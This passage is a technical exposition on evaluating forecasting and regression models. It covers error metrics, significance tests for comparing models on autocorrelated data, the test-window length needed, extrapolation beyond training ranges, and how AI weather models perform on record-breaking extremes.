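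Chittamuru and colleagues conclude that R² is unstable on such short windows whatever the model, noting that even a formula with only three coefficients, which can hardly overfit, had a negative average R² there (−2.8). The small denominator does seem to be the main cause in that case, since the formula's RMSE was 107 L/h, not far above its 94 to 96 L/h under the other two schemes. Ridge regression, with only speed over ground among the inputs, had an average R² of −12.2 on the independent blocks, but its RMSE also rose to 157 L/h, from 98 L/h on contiguous blocks. Its predictions were worse, so its negative R² was not just an artefact of the small denominator.

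MASE divides the forecast error by the average change in the training data, which can be close to zero. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared forecasting methods on several groups of series, including 47 from the Danish electricity grid. One of the 47 was the hydroelectric output of an area with no hydroelectric plants. The output was nearly constant, so the divisor was almost zero, and any forecast that wasn't almost exactly constant got a very large MASE. This one series raised two neural models' average MASE over the whole group to the order of a million, so their MASE on it must have been around 50 million.

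When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, the result for this group was the same with or without the hydro series. They now drop any series that takes fewer than three distinct values in the data before the forecast. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so a method that is slightly better on most series can rank first even if it has very large errors on a few.

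Their results also show why a MASE of 1 is not a reliable dividing line. Every method's score shifts when the test period is calmer or more turbulent than the training period, from which q is calculated, or when the forecast is further ahead than the step that q measures. On daily exchange rates, a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier had a MASE of 2.41, and the best of the thirteen methods had 2.39. On monthly Wikipedia page views, the equivalent naive forecast had 0.82. A model with a MASE of 0.9 would have been worse than the naive forecast on the page views, but far better than anything they tested on the exchange rates.

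Readers can spot all of these cases if a paper reports the RMSE in the target's unit, next to the standard deviation of the measured values and the error of the reference.

### A formula with three coefficients

The three-coefficient formula is also the best reference available for the ship, where persistence is out of the question. Water resistance grows roughly with the square of a ship's speed. Power is resistance times speed, so it grows with the cube, and fuel flow is roughly proportional to power. Chittamuru and colleagues added a term for the draft, since a heavily loaded ship needs more fuel, and fitted the coefficients to the training data:

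fuel flow in L/h = 0.2184v³ + 402.97d − 2118.97,

where v is the speed over ground in knots and d the mean draft in metres. At the constant draft of the final test period, 5.995 m, the formula reduces to 297 + 0.2184v³. That is 515 L/h at 10 knots and 896 L/h at 14 knots.

The table compares the formula with the models on the final test period. For each tree model, it shows the result from whichever of the three tuning schemes had the lowest RMSE on that period. This selection favours the tree models.

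| Model | Speed inputs | RMSE (L/h) | Within 15% | Skill against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Over ground | 86 | 67.2% | 0 |
| Random Forest | Over ground | 114 | 62.7% | −0.74 |
| XGBoost | Over ground | 90 | 67.5% | −0.09 |
| Ridge regression | Over ground | 65 | 82.5% | 0.43 |
| XGBoost | Both | 62 | 78.4% | 0.48 |
| Ridge regression | Both | 58 | 89.4% | 0.55 |

With the inputs a planner has, the formula had a lower RMSE than every tuned tree model, even though the trees also had wind and wave data. The best XGBoost model had a slightly larger share of predictions within 15 per cent than the formula. XGBoost clearly beat the formula only when it was also given the speed through the water, which the formula doesn't use and a planner can't know before departure.

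XGBoost's best R² on the planner's inputs is 0.69, below the formula's 0.71. Without that comparison, 0.69 could pass for a decent result. Chittamuru and colleagues suspect that the trees did worse because their data, from one ship over less than a year, covered a narrow range of conditions, and that data from more ships and seasons might narrow or reverse the gap.

A reference that beats every model in validation can still lose to one of them on later data. On the expanding window, the formula had a validation RMSE of 94 L/h, compared with 101 for the best of the five tuned models. Choosing the formula on that basis would have given an RMSE about 21 L/h higher on the final test than choosing ridge regression. Ridge regression's squared error on that test was 43 per cent lower than the formula's. This comparison is more informative than an MSE of 4,230 alone, but it rests on a single window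 with about nine days' worth of cruising at one draft.

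## How certain is an error figure from one window?

Ridge regression's RMSE of 65 L/h on the last fifth of the ship record comes from about 777,000 records. The instruments logged them one second apart, so each adds little information to the one before it, and all of them come from a single period at a single draft. The RMSE is therefore less certain than it would be with that many independent records, which would make it almost exact.

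### How many independent readings a window holds

Statisticians call a model's squared errors on the test records its losses, so the MSE is the average loss. The average of n independent losses with variance s² has a variance of s²/n. If losses k steps apart have a correlation of ρ(k), the variance of their average is instead about

(s²/n) × (1 + 2ρ(1) + 2ρ(2) + 2ρ(3) + …).

The formula applies to averages of any stable series. *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026), for instance, uses it for the output of a network simulation. Dividing n by the second bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. If successive losses have a correlation of r, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the bracket equals (1 + r)/(1 − r), so

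effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

One reading a second for a day gives 86,400 records. If their losses have a correlation time T of 600 seconds, successive losses have a correlation of exp(−1/600), or 0.9983, and the records are equivalent to about 72 independent ones, one for every 20 minutes (twice the correlation time). Logging ten times a second would produce 864,000 records, still equivalent to only about 72 independent ones, so the only way to get more evidence is to test for longer.

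If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the MSE has a relative standard error of √(2/72), or 17 per cent, and the RMSE about half that. An RMSE of 65 L/h from such a day would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±11 L/h. Treating all 86,400 records as independent would give ±0.3 L/h. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) warns of the same mistake in fluid-flow simulations, where it leads engineers to conclude too early that a result has settled.

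T is the correlation time of the losses, which can be shorter than that of the errors because if two normal errors have a correlation of ρ, their squares have a correlation of ρ². But a factor missing from the inputs, such as a current or a weather system, can keep the errors similar for many hours. If the ship's losses had a correlation time of six hours, nine days of cruising would be equivalent to only 18 independent readings, and the interval around 65 L/h would be about ±21 L/h.

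The normal formula also understates the uncertainty when a few very large misses dominate the MSE. A block bootstrap does not assume normally distributed errors. The builder cuts the test period into blocks longer than the correlation time, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill a period of the original length, and computes the RMSE. The spread of the RMSE over a thousand repeats gives an uncertainty interval. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) sets out the theory of such intervals for the RMSE and the MAPE.

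### Comparing two models on the same records

*Physics-informed machine learning* notes that comparing two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap makes real differences harder to detect. Both models face the same difficult hours, so their losses rise and fall together. Suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of s, and the two sets of losses have a correlation of 0.9. With n independent records, the two 95 per cent intervals stop overlapping only when the models' MSEs differ by 3.9s/√n. A test on the difference between the losses requires a gap of only 0.88s/√n.

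The usual test of this kind is the Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, describe it and several variants:

1. For each of the P test points, subtract the second model's loss from the first's: dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ².
2. Average these differences to get d̄. If it is positive, the first model did worse.
3. Estimate a variance that allows for autocorrelation, V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁), where γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart and h is the number of steps ahead that the models forecast. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of an ideal forecast have no correlation beyond that.
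4. Compute √P × d̄/√V. If the models are equally accurate and P is large, the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time.
5. For small samples, multiply the result by √((P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P) and take the limits from the t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed this correction in 1997.

With 14 test points and forecasts four steps ahead, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.75 and raises the limit from 1.96 to 2.16.

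Even with the correction, the test finds differences too often in short samples. Shin and Schor simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts, for which a test at the 5 per cent level should find a difference 5 per cent of the time. With 75 test points and forecasts 12 steps ahead, the original version found one 16.0 per cent of the time and the corrected version 10.8 per cent. The rates were almost as high in a second simulation, where the differences had no correlation beyond the 11 steps that the variance formula covers, so the main cause is that 75 points are too few to estimate V well. A variant whose limits allow for the noise in V found a difference 5.2 per cent of the time.

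A simpler method uses block averages. The builder cuts the test window into a few long blocks, averages the loss difference within each and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages. This needs no estimate of V as long as the blocks are long enough to be roughly independent. In the first simulation, its false-alarm rate was between 4.5 and 6.2 per cent, depending on the number of blocks. However, a test on only a few averages can miss a real difference. With 1,000 test points and one-step forecasts, the test detected a real difference 19 per cent of the time with two blocks and 71 per cent with ten, compared with 75 to 81 per cent for the versions that estimate V.

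If the loss differences drift slowly, a better variance estimate may not be enough to make the Diebold–Mariano test reliable. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that as autocorrelation grows, the test first loses power to detect real differences and then starts to report differences that don't exist. Comparisons with a naive reference are especially prone to this problem, because a constant forecast can be wrong in the same direction for years. It may then be harder to show that a good model beats a poor reference than that it beats a nearly equal model. Anyone who reports a skill score should therefore plot the loss differences over time before trusting a significance test on them.

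### The ship study's hundred blocks

Chittamuru and colleagues compared ridge regression with the two tree models by dividing the final test period into 100 equal blocks, each covering just over two hours of cruising, and averaging the difference in squared error within each block. They then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 100 averages by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same model. Using ranks stops a few blocks with very large errors from deciding the outcome.

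Ridge regression was compared with two tree models under three tuning schemes and three sets of inputs, and it had the lower error in 62 to 77 of the 100 blocks. All 18 comparisons were significant after a correction for the 27 tests in the study. The largest p-value, the probability of a result at least this clear if the models were equally accurate, was 0.0058. The only comparison in the study that wasn't significant was between the two tree models.

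The test treats the block averages as roughly independent, but two-hour blocks may not be, since a weather system can last for a day or more. Suppose the winners of adjacent blocks have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades geometrically as blocks get further apart. The 100 blocks would then be equivalent to about 33 independent ones. If the models were equally good, winning 62 of the 100 blocks would be only 1.4 standard deviations above an even split, while winning 77 would still be 3.1 above. So the clearest results would probably still hold with longer-lasting correlation, but the narrowest might not.

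The 18 comparisons also provide less evidence than 18 separate experiments would. They all use the same nine days' worth of measured fuel flow, and for each set of inputs, ridge regression produced the same fitted model under all three tuning schemes.

### Variation between windows

Tests on blocks from one window cannot measure how much the result would change in another. Let v be the variance in a model's measured error due to the limited number of records in a window, and τ² the variance of its true error across windows. The average measured error over W independent windows then has a variance of (τ² + v)/W. Collecting more records within a window reduces v but does not change τ².

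In the ship data, τ² seems to be large. With both speeds among the inputs, Chittamuru and colleagues found that XGBoost's RMSE averaged 72 L/h across five contiguous validation blocks, with a standard deviation of 15. Ridge regression's averaged 86, with a standard deviation of 13. XGBoost's average validation RMSE was lower than ridge regression's under all three tuning schemes, by 5 to 27 L/h. On the final test period, its RMSE was higher under all three, by 4 to 16 L/h, and each of those test-period differences was significant in the block test.

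XGBoost led in validation partly because its settings were the best of 25 tried on the same blocks. Ridge regression's lead in the final period may also be due to the constant draft, which probably put the tree models at a disadvantage. All 100 blocks had that draft, so the significance test supports ridge regression's lead only for that period and draft. A period with several drafts might have produced a different winner.

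Shin and Schor reproduced a comparison between professional and persistence forecasts of US output growth in three separate decades of 40 quarters each. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the professionals' advantage was significant at the 5 per cent level in 1987–1996, but it was not significant even at the 10 per cent level in either of the next two decades.

Refitting a model with different random seeds shows how much its error varies by chance in the fitting, but not how much it would vary between windows. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the average MASE of the three methods that depend on a seed varied by less than 8 per cent over three seeds. They scored every series from one forecast origin, 1 January 2026, and name this as a limitation, because testing many series from the same date can't show how the ranking would change at another date.

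### A study that fixed its detectable difference in advance

Nicolaysen (2 November 2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, calculated beforehand how small a difference could be detected with each of two test windows. The study forecasts carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated, in nine bidding zones (areas with their own electricity price) in Norway and Sweden. Every forecast starts at midnight and covers the next 96 hours.

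Three of the models, two sizes of Mistral AI's Timestral and Amazon's Chronos-2, were pretrained on many other series and applied here without refitting. The two baselines are SARIMA, a classical statistical model with a daily cycle, and GBM, a set of boosted trees. Nicolaysen fitted both baselines on data that ended about a year before each test window began, while the pretrained models received the latest 8,192 hours at every forecast origin. The comparison therefore also reflects how old the baselines' fits were.

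The first test covers 361 daily origins in 2025. The pretrained models might have seen data from that year in training, so a second test uses only the 14 origins from 16 to 29 October 2026, after all three models were released. Nicolaysen fixed and time-stamped the design, the analysis code and the decision rule before running any pretrained model.

Each origin gives one loss, the MAPE over the 96 hours, averaged across the nine zones. The first test therefore has only 361 losses per model, although it contains more than 300,000 hourly errors. Nicolaysen used the corrected Diebold–Mariano test to compare the models' losses, with h = 4 because four-day forecasts issued daily overlap.

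The minimum detectable difference is the true difference that such a test would find significant 80 per cent of the time:

minimum detectable difference = (t₉₇.₅ + t₈₀)/c × √(V/n).

Here n is the number of origins, c is the small-sample factor from step 5, and t₉₇.₅ and t₈₀ are the 97.5th and 80th percentiles of the t distribution. V is the variance allowing for autocorrelation, estimated at 7.65 from the difference between the two baselines in 2025. With 361 origins the formula gives 0.413 percentage points, and with 14 it gives 2.989. Nicolaysen decided in advance to report any smaller difference in the second test as "not determined", whatever its p-value.

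| Comparison | Lead in 2025 (points of MAPE) | Lead in October 2026 | p-value, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M over SARIMA | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.069 |
| Timestral-5M over GBM | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.0002 |
| Timestral-209M over SARIMA | 1.35 | 1.33 | 0.0023 |
| Timestral-209M over GBM | 1.13 | 1.22 | < 0.0001 |
| Chronos-2 over SARIMA | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.081 |
| Chronos-2 over GBM | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |

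In 2025, all six leads were significant, with p-values below 0.0001. In October 2026, the leads were similar in size, but all six counted as not determined, even though four had p-values below 0.05.

A rule that overrides a p-value of less than 0.0001 is generally stricter than necessary, because a measured difference of about 71 per cent of the minimum detectable difference would already be significant if V were as planned. But these differences are only 24 to 44 per cent of that minimum. They were significant because V, re-estimated from 14 origins, was very small. For Timestral-209M against GBM, the reported statistics imply a V of about 4.6 in 2025 and 0.04 in October 2026. With the 2025 value, the October statistic would be about 1.6 instead of 18.0, below the significance limit of 2.16.

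Fourteen four-day forecasts started on successive days cover 17 days, so only about four of them can be chosen without overlap. A calm fortnight can make the loss differences look almost constant. In one of the nine zones, carbon intensity was exactly constant for the whole window. In two others, more than 40 per cent of the hourly values were missing and Nicolaysen filled them in. The leads were slightly larger, at 0.98 to 1.66 points, over the six zones with no filled values.

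The second test still adds some evidence, since its six leads are in the direction and of roughly the size one would expect if the 2025 result were right. They are not independent confirmations, though, because all six use the same fortnight. Nicolaysen also compared the models' full predicted ranges with those of SARIMA on the same 14 origins. The plan set no minimum detectable difference for that comparison, and the reported p-values, which are below 0.0001, probably depend on the same kind of unreliable variance estimate.

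### When a few records decide the score

The effective sample size can be small even without autocorrelation if only a few records help show which model is better. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, studies forecasts of rare events, such as the loss that a stock index should exceed on only 2.5 per cent of days. On ordinary days, the less cautious of two forecasts typically scores slightly better, by an amount known in advance. Only exceedances, the days when the outcome falls beyond a forecast, can reverse this advantage.

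In 250-day windows for seven stock indices, the median comparison contained nine exceedances. When a significant Diebold–Mariano result favoured the less cautious model, it contradicted the models' ranking over all the other days in 18.4 per cent of cases, compared with 6.9 per cent when it favoured the more cautious model. Coelho found that bootstrapping the test statistic removed most of this bias in simulations.

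A test window may happen to contain few of the hours in which XGBoost mispredicts the ship's fuel flow by a very large amount. The model would then look much better than it is, and the narrow spread of its losses in that window would make the result look precise. A builder can check for this by counting how many separate episodes, rather than records, make up half of the total squared error.

### Many models and repeated tests on one window

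If a builder runs 27 independent tests at the 5 per cent level on models that are all equally good, the chance of at least one false result is 75 per cent. Chittamuru and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. The Holm correction is stricter and limits the chance of any false result. Nicolaysen's four low p-values all stayed below 0.01 after the Holm correction, which shows that correcting for the number of tests can't make up for a poor variance estimate.

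Picking the best of several finished models makes its error look too low, just as picking the best of several settings does. If 13 models were equally good and their measured RMSEs had independent standard errors of 5 L/h, the one with the lowest RMSE would on average appear about 8 L/h better than it is. The effect is smaller in practice because models scored on the same records share much of the chance error in their scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found five methods statistically tied with the best on hourly weather series, and no significant differences on exchange rates. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) concludes that the uncertainty in its loss differences is about as large as the gaps between its top-ranked models.

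A builder who tests a model, changes it and tests it again on the same window is choosing between versions, just as with a validation set, even if months pass between the tests. Version 1.4 of the baselines had already had its final test on the first half of 2026, so Nicolaysen left that window out. This excluded about 176 origins after the October 2025 release of Chronos-2, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.6 points. Any earlier tuning on the window would probably have favoured the baselines, so a lead for Chronos-2 there would still have been informative if the study had labelled the window as reused.

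Someone who reruns the test every week as the window grows and stops at the first significant result will find false differences far more than 5 per cent of the time. Coelho constructs confidence intervals that remain valid however often the results are checked. In simulations, these intervals needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many observations to match the power of a single Diebold–Mariano test.

### Choosing the length from the smallest difference that matters

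The formula for the minimum detectable difference also works in reverse. The builder first decides how large a difference would change a decision, for instance whether to replace a simple model with one that costs more to run. The length of the window then follows from V. With Nicolaysen's V of 7.65 and four-day forecasts issued daily, the requirements are:

| Smallest difference that matters (points of MAPE) | Daily origins needed |
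|---|---|
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 249 |
| 0.25 | about 970 |

For long windows, halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the length required, and detecting a quarter of a point would take more than two and a half years. V has to be estimated from earlier data, such as the loss differences on the validation set, and those data should cover both calm and difficult periods. Nicolaysen's value of V was cautious. The 2025 statistics imply a V between 3.0 and 5.3 for the comparisons with the pretrained models, so somewhat shorter windows would have been enough.

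The normal formula requires about 190 independent readings to estimate a single model's RMSE to within 10 per cent. That takes 64 hours of data if the losses have a correlation time of ten minutes, but more than a year if the correlation time is a day. These lengths allow only for the variation that V or the correlation time captures, so 64 hours of cruising in one week would still leave out every other season and draft.

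The test may need to cover a longer period than the model will run between refits. The builder can then use several rolling-origin windows, each as long as the refit interval, and pool their losses. For example, a city that recalibrates its gas sensors twice a year and needs a year of losses could score two successive half-years, with a refit in between, and compare the two results.

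## What has been shown if the test inputs lie in the same range as the training inputs?

If every input in the held-out window stayed within its training range, a low error shows that the model can predict well at a later time under conditions similar to those it was trained on, which many models fail to do. Builders often conclude from this that the model generalises, but the test provides no information about conditions outside those ranges, and matching ranges are weak evidence that the conditions were similar. A longer window makes the error figure more certain, but only for the conditions that occurred during it.

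### Each input in range, the combination new

Suppose the warmest hours in the nitrogen dioxide sensor's training data reached 24 °C at 50 per cent relative humidity, and the dampest reached 95 per cent at 8 °C. An evening at 23 °C and 90 per cent is within both ranges, but the air holds more than 18 grams of water per cubic metre, compared with about 11 in the warmest training hours and 8 in the dampest. If the electrode responds to the amount of water in the air, the model has to extrapolate, and checking each input separately would not reveal this.

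The number of possible combinations of input values grows very quickly with the number of inputs. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of physics tests for river models, describes the state of a catchment with six quantities: rain, temperature, evaporative demand, and the water held in soil, snow and the ground. Dividing each into ten bins gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5 per cent of the combinations.

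It is much easier for a new day to pass the range check than to match an earlier day's combination. If the days were independent and spread evenly over the million combinations, a new day would set a new high or low in one of the six quantities only about 0.08 per cent of the time (6 × 2/14,611), but 98.5 per cent of the time it would have a combination that no earlier day had.

Real days are not spread evenly over the million combinations. Many combinations, such as deep snow at 30 °C, can't occur, and ordinary days resemble each other, so a typical new day has closer precedents than this calculation suggests. The days without close precedents tend to be the unusual ones, which have little weight in an average error.

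Logging more often adds few new combinations of input values. The ship's 3.88 million records outnumber the million bins, but they cover only about 45 days of cruising at a few drafts, with about 1,080 hourly values of wave height.

How much gaps in the training data matter depends on the model. A linear regression assumes that an extra knot of speed adds the same amount of fuel at every draft, so it can predict fuel use for a combination of speed and draft that is missing from the training data, and the prediction will be right if the assumption holds there. A tree model doesn't assume this and has to learn what happens in each region from the records in it. If the test window has no records from a region either, a low test error can't show which model to trust there.

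### How far is a record from the training data?

Checking whether a test record lies inside the convex hull of the training records is stricter than checking each input's range separately. With two inputs, the hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the training points on a plot. The muggy evening is inside the rectangle formed by the two ranges but outside the hull, unless some training hours were similarly warm and damp.

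With many inputs, the test of whether new points lie in the convex hull of the training data becomes too strict. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 argument by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new points in high-dimensional data are very likely to lie outside the hull. As an extreme example, suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs. Each of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible records is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a corner is in the hull only if it appears in the training data. A million training records cover at most 0.1 per cent of the corners, so if all corners are equally likely, more than 99.9 per cent of new records are outside the hull, even though every input is in range.

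If nearly every test record is outside the hull, models that do well on such records are already extrapolating in this sense. The hull then can't separate the predictions to trust from the ones to doubt, and a measure of distance is more useful. Meyer and Pebesma proposed one in 2021 for maps made with machine learning, and called the region where a model's test error should hold its area of applicability. The method has four steps:

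1. Put all inputs on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the fitted model.
2. For a new record, find the distance to the nearest training record and divide it by the average distance between training records. The result is the dissimilarity index.
3. Compute the same index for every training record, but look for its nearest neighbour only in other cross-validation folds.
4. Take the largest of these training values, leaving out outliers, as the threshold. New records below it are inside the area of applicability.

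If training records are 2.0 apart on average and a new record is 0.9 from the nearest training record, its index is 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45. If the threshold were 0.30, the new record would be outside it.

Step 3 makes the area depend on how the builder cut the folds. If someone shuffles one-second data into folds, almost every record has a neighbour one second away in another fold, so the threshold is close to zero and nearly all later records fall outside the area. This is fair, because the error from shuffled folds applies only to records right next to the training data. Contiguous blocks give a higher threshold and usually a higher error.

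The importance weights are a weak point. If the ship had always sailed at one draft during training, the model would have learned nothing about draft and given it zero importance, so the index would not react to a new draft. The index also depends only on the inputs, so it can miss sensor drift.

Disagreement between copies of a neural network trained from different random starts is another possible warning sign. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) examines this for networks that predict river flow. At extreme flows, the spread between copies was larger for predictions with larger errors, but the size of the spread did not match the size of the errors. A forecaster could therefore use the spread to decide which predictions to double-check, but not as an error bar.

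### Klemeš's hierarchy of tests

Hydrologists have long had a way to test models under unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that the harder the task a model will face, the harder its test should be. The scheme has four tests:

| Test | The modeller fits on | The modeller scores on |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period on the same river |
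| Differential split-sample | Wet years, for example | Dry years on the same river |
| Proxy-basin | A neighbouring river | The river of interest |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years on a neighbouring river | Dry years on the river of interest |

A low error on a later period with inputs in the same range corresponds to passing the split-sample test, the easiest of Klemeš's four tests. Someone who wants to predict flows in a drier climate should at least run the differential test. Klemeš regarded even full success as only "a necessary, rather than a sufficient, condition" for the model to be adequate. A model that fails in the dry years on record is unsuitable for a drier future, but one that passes may still fail in a worse drought.

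Andréassian and colleagues (2009), in *Crash tests for hydrological models*, ran all four tests on 600 French catchments with GR4J, the smaller of the two river models in the split-sample studies described earlier. The median efficiency (the hydrologists' R², here computed on the square roots of the flows) was 0.80 in the split-sample test and 0.79 in the differential one. With parameters from other catchments, the corresponding medians were 0.55 and 0.54. Using another river's parameters therefore lowered the median efficiency much more than testing in a contrasting climate did.

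The differential test uses only one contrast per river. In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) compared many more periods for each of 216 catchments in south-east Australia. They slid a ten-year window along each record, fitted three models at every position of the window and scored each fit on the others. In a 40-year record the window has 31 positions, which give 462 ordered pairs of periods that don't overlap. These pairs are far from independent, because the record contains only four separate decades.

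The models misjudged the average volume of runoff in a consistent direction when the climate changed between the two periods. Such errors can have little effect on an efficiency score. If a river's flow has a standard deviation equal to its mean, overestimating every flow by 20 per cent of the mean lowers the efficiency by only 0.04, but a reservoir manager would be planning with a fifth more water than will arrive. This may partly explain why the French differential test lowered the scores so little, although the French periods may also have differed less.

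Some differences between the training and test periods can turn out not to matter. Vormoor, Heistermann and colleagues (2018), in *Hydrological model parameter (in)stability*, expected a model fitted to years with spring snowmelt floods to do badly in years with autumn rain floods. In five Norwegian catchments, performance fell by 5 to 17 per cent on average when they used the fitted parameters in a different period, but it fell no further when the type of flood changed too. They also cite Fowler and colleagues (2016), who found that many failures in differential tests come from the way hydrologists fit the models, so a model that fails such a test can pass when fitted with a better method.

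The differential test is harder for machine-learning models. Behfar, Booij and Nourani (2024), in *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change*, compared two conceptual models with a classic AI model and a deep-learning model. Both kinds captured how rivers respond to rain, but the conceptual models did better on the differential test. Li and colleagues cite a similar result from 2022, in which deep-learning models tended to lose more accuracy than well-calibrated process-based models on floods beyond the training record.

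The same test would suit the ship. The model's builder could train it on the shallower drafts and test it on the deepest, or train it on calm weather and test it on rough weather. The final test period happened to be a version of this test, but only a partial one because the draft never changed.

### Predictions that stop at the edge

Some models, such as Random Forests, can't predict values outside the range of their training targets. This is because each tree in a Random Forest predicts the average training target of the group that a new record falls into. The three-coefficient formula for the ship gives a fuel flow of 896 L/h at 14 knots and 1,191 L/h at 16 knots, both at the final period's draft. A Random Forest trained only on flows up to 896 L/h would be at least 295 L/h too low at 16 knots, however many records it had.

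Chittamuru and colleagues describe both of their tree models as bounded in this way, but that's only roughly true of XGBoost, because a sum of trees can exceed the highest training target. Suppose the target is 0 when two switches are off and 1 when either one is on, and the training data never have both on. Boosted trees with one split each learn that each switch adds 1, so they predict 2 when both are on. Random Forest can't predict more than 1. XGBoost still can't follow a trend in speed beyond the fastest training record, because no tree has a split there and the prediction stays flat.

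In the ship's final test period, measured fuel flows ranged from about 240 to 1,150 L/h, excluding outliers. With both speeds among its inputs, Random Forest gave predictions ranging only from 445 to 845 L/h. The bound that Chittamuru and colleagues describe can't easily explain the lower end of the predictions. Their formula, fitted to the training data, gives 316 L/h for 10 knots at a draft of 5.5 m, so flows below 445 L/h were probably common in training.

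The ship's draft is a better explanation for the missing low predictions. Chittamuru and colleagues used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. At the final period's draft, the contribution from draft was positive for every record, between about 20 and 105 L/h for Random Forest. The trees had presumably learned that this draft goes with high fuel flow, which raised their predictions even when the ship was sailing slowly. Averaging over many trees also pulls predictions towards the middle. Comparing the range of fuel flows in the training data with the range of predictions would show how much the bound contributed at the upper end.

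A model builder who wants to keep the trees can fit the cubic formula first and then train the trees on its residuals. At speeds above the highest in the training data, the prediction then follows the cubic curve, which is an improvement as long as the physics behind the curve still holds at those speeds.

### Record-breaking weather

The largest tests beyond the training range come from weather forecasting. Zhang and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, to find the record high temperature, low temperature and wind speed for each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Developers had trained most of the AI models in the study on that period. Over land in 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 cases that broke the heat record, 32,991 that broke the cold record and 53,345 that broke the wind record.

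Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models from 2022 and 2023 (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On all the data for 2020, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. On record-breaking weather, HRES was better at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts of heat records were too low, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

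Two studies from October 2026 dispute this reading. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature on a certain type of day is normally distributed around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the model correctly predicts the mean, 38 °C. The old record is 40 °C.

| Days included in the score | Share of such days | Their average temperature | Average underprediction |
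|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The underprediction grows almost linearly, although this model has no cap and makes the best possible forecast of the mean. HRES avoids this because it simulates one possible future instead of averaging over many. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of the Centre's physics ensemble (a set of 50 simulations from slightly different starting points) for more than 80 per cent of heat records.

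Because selecting cases by outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still did better. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on a coarser grid. For heat, the AI models had lower errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but higher errors when scored against HRES's own starting analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had lower errors against both, so the case against the older AI models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

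Newer AI systems produce ensembles, so they can be tested more fairly, by how much probability each system gave to a record before it happened. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the Centre's physics ensemble over land in 2022. Their main score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the old record, and it penalises false alarms as well as misses. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. For wind, three of the four scored better at both lead times, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, scored 29 per cent worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead.

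For heat far beyond the old record, the AI ensembles' lead grew to between 55 and 62 per cent, but only 28 cases in the year were that extreme. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so most of the AI systems' gain came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI system, were 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's. The cold cases are better evidence that AI systems can predict extremes when they happen. On the 203 most extreme, WeatherNext 2's average tail score was about half that of the physics ensemble (lower is better).

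Wessel and colleagues studied heat alone, on a finer grid. Of the heat records in 2022, 39 to 45 per cent were above every member of the physics ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent, so much of that gap was a correctable bias. WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score for forecasts made three days ahead. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it didn't. WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics ensemble's score by 24 per cent, and the corrected ensemble improved on it by 14 per cent.

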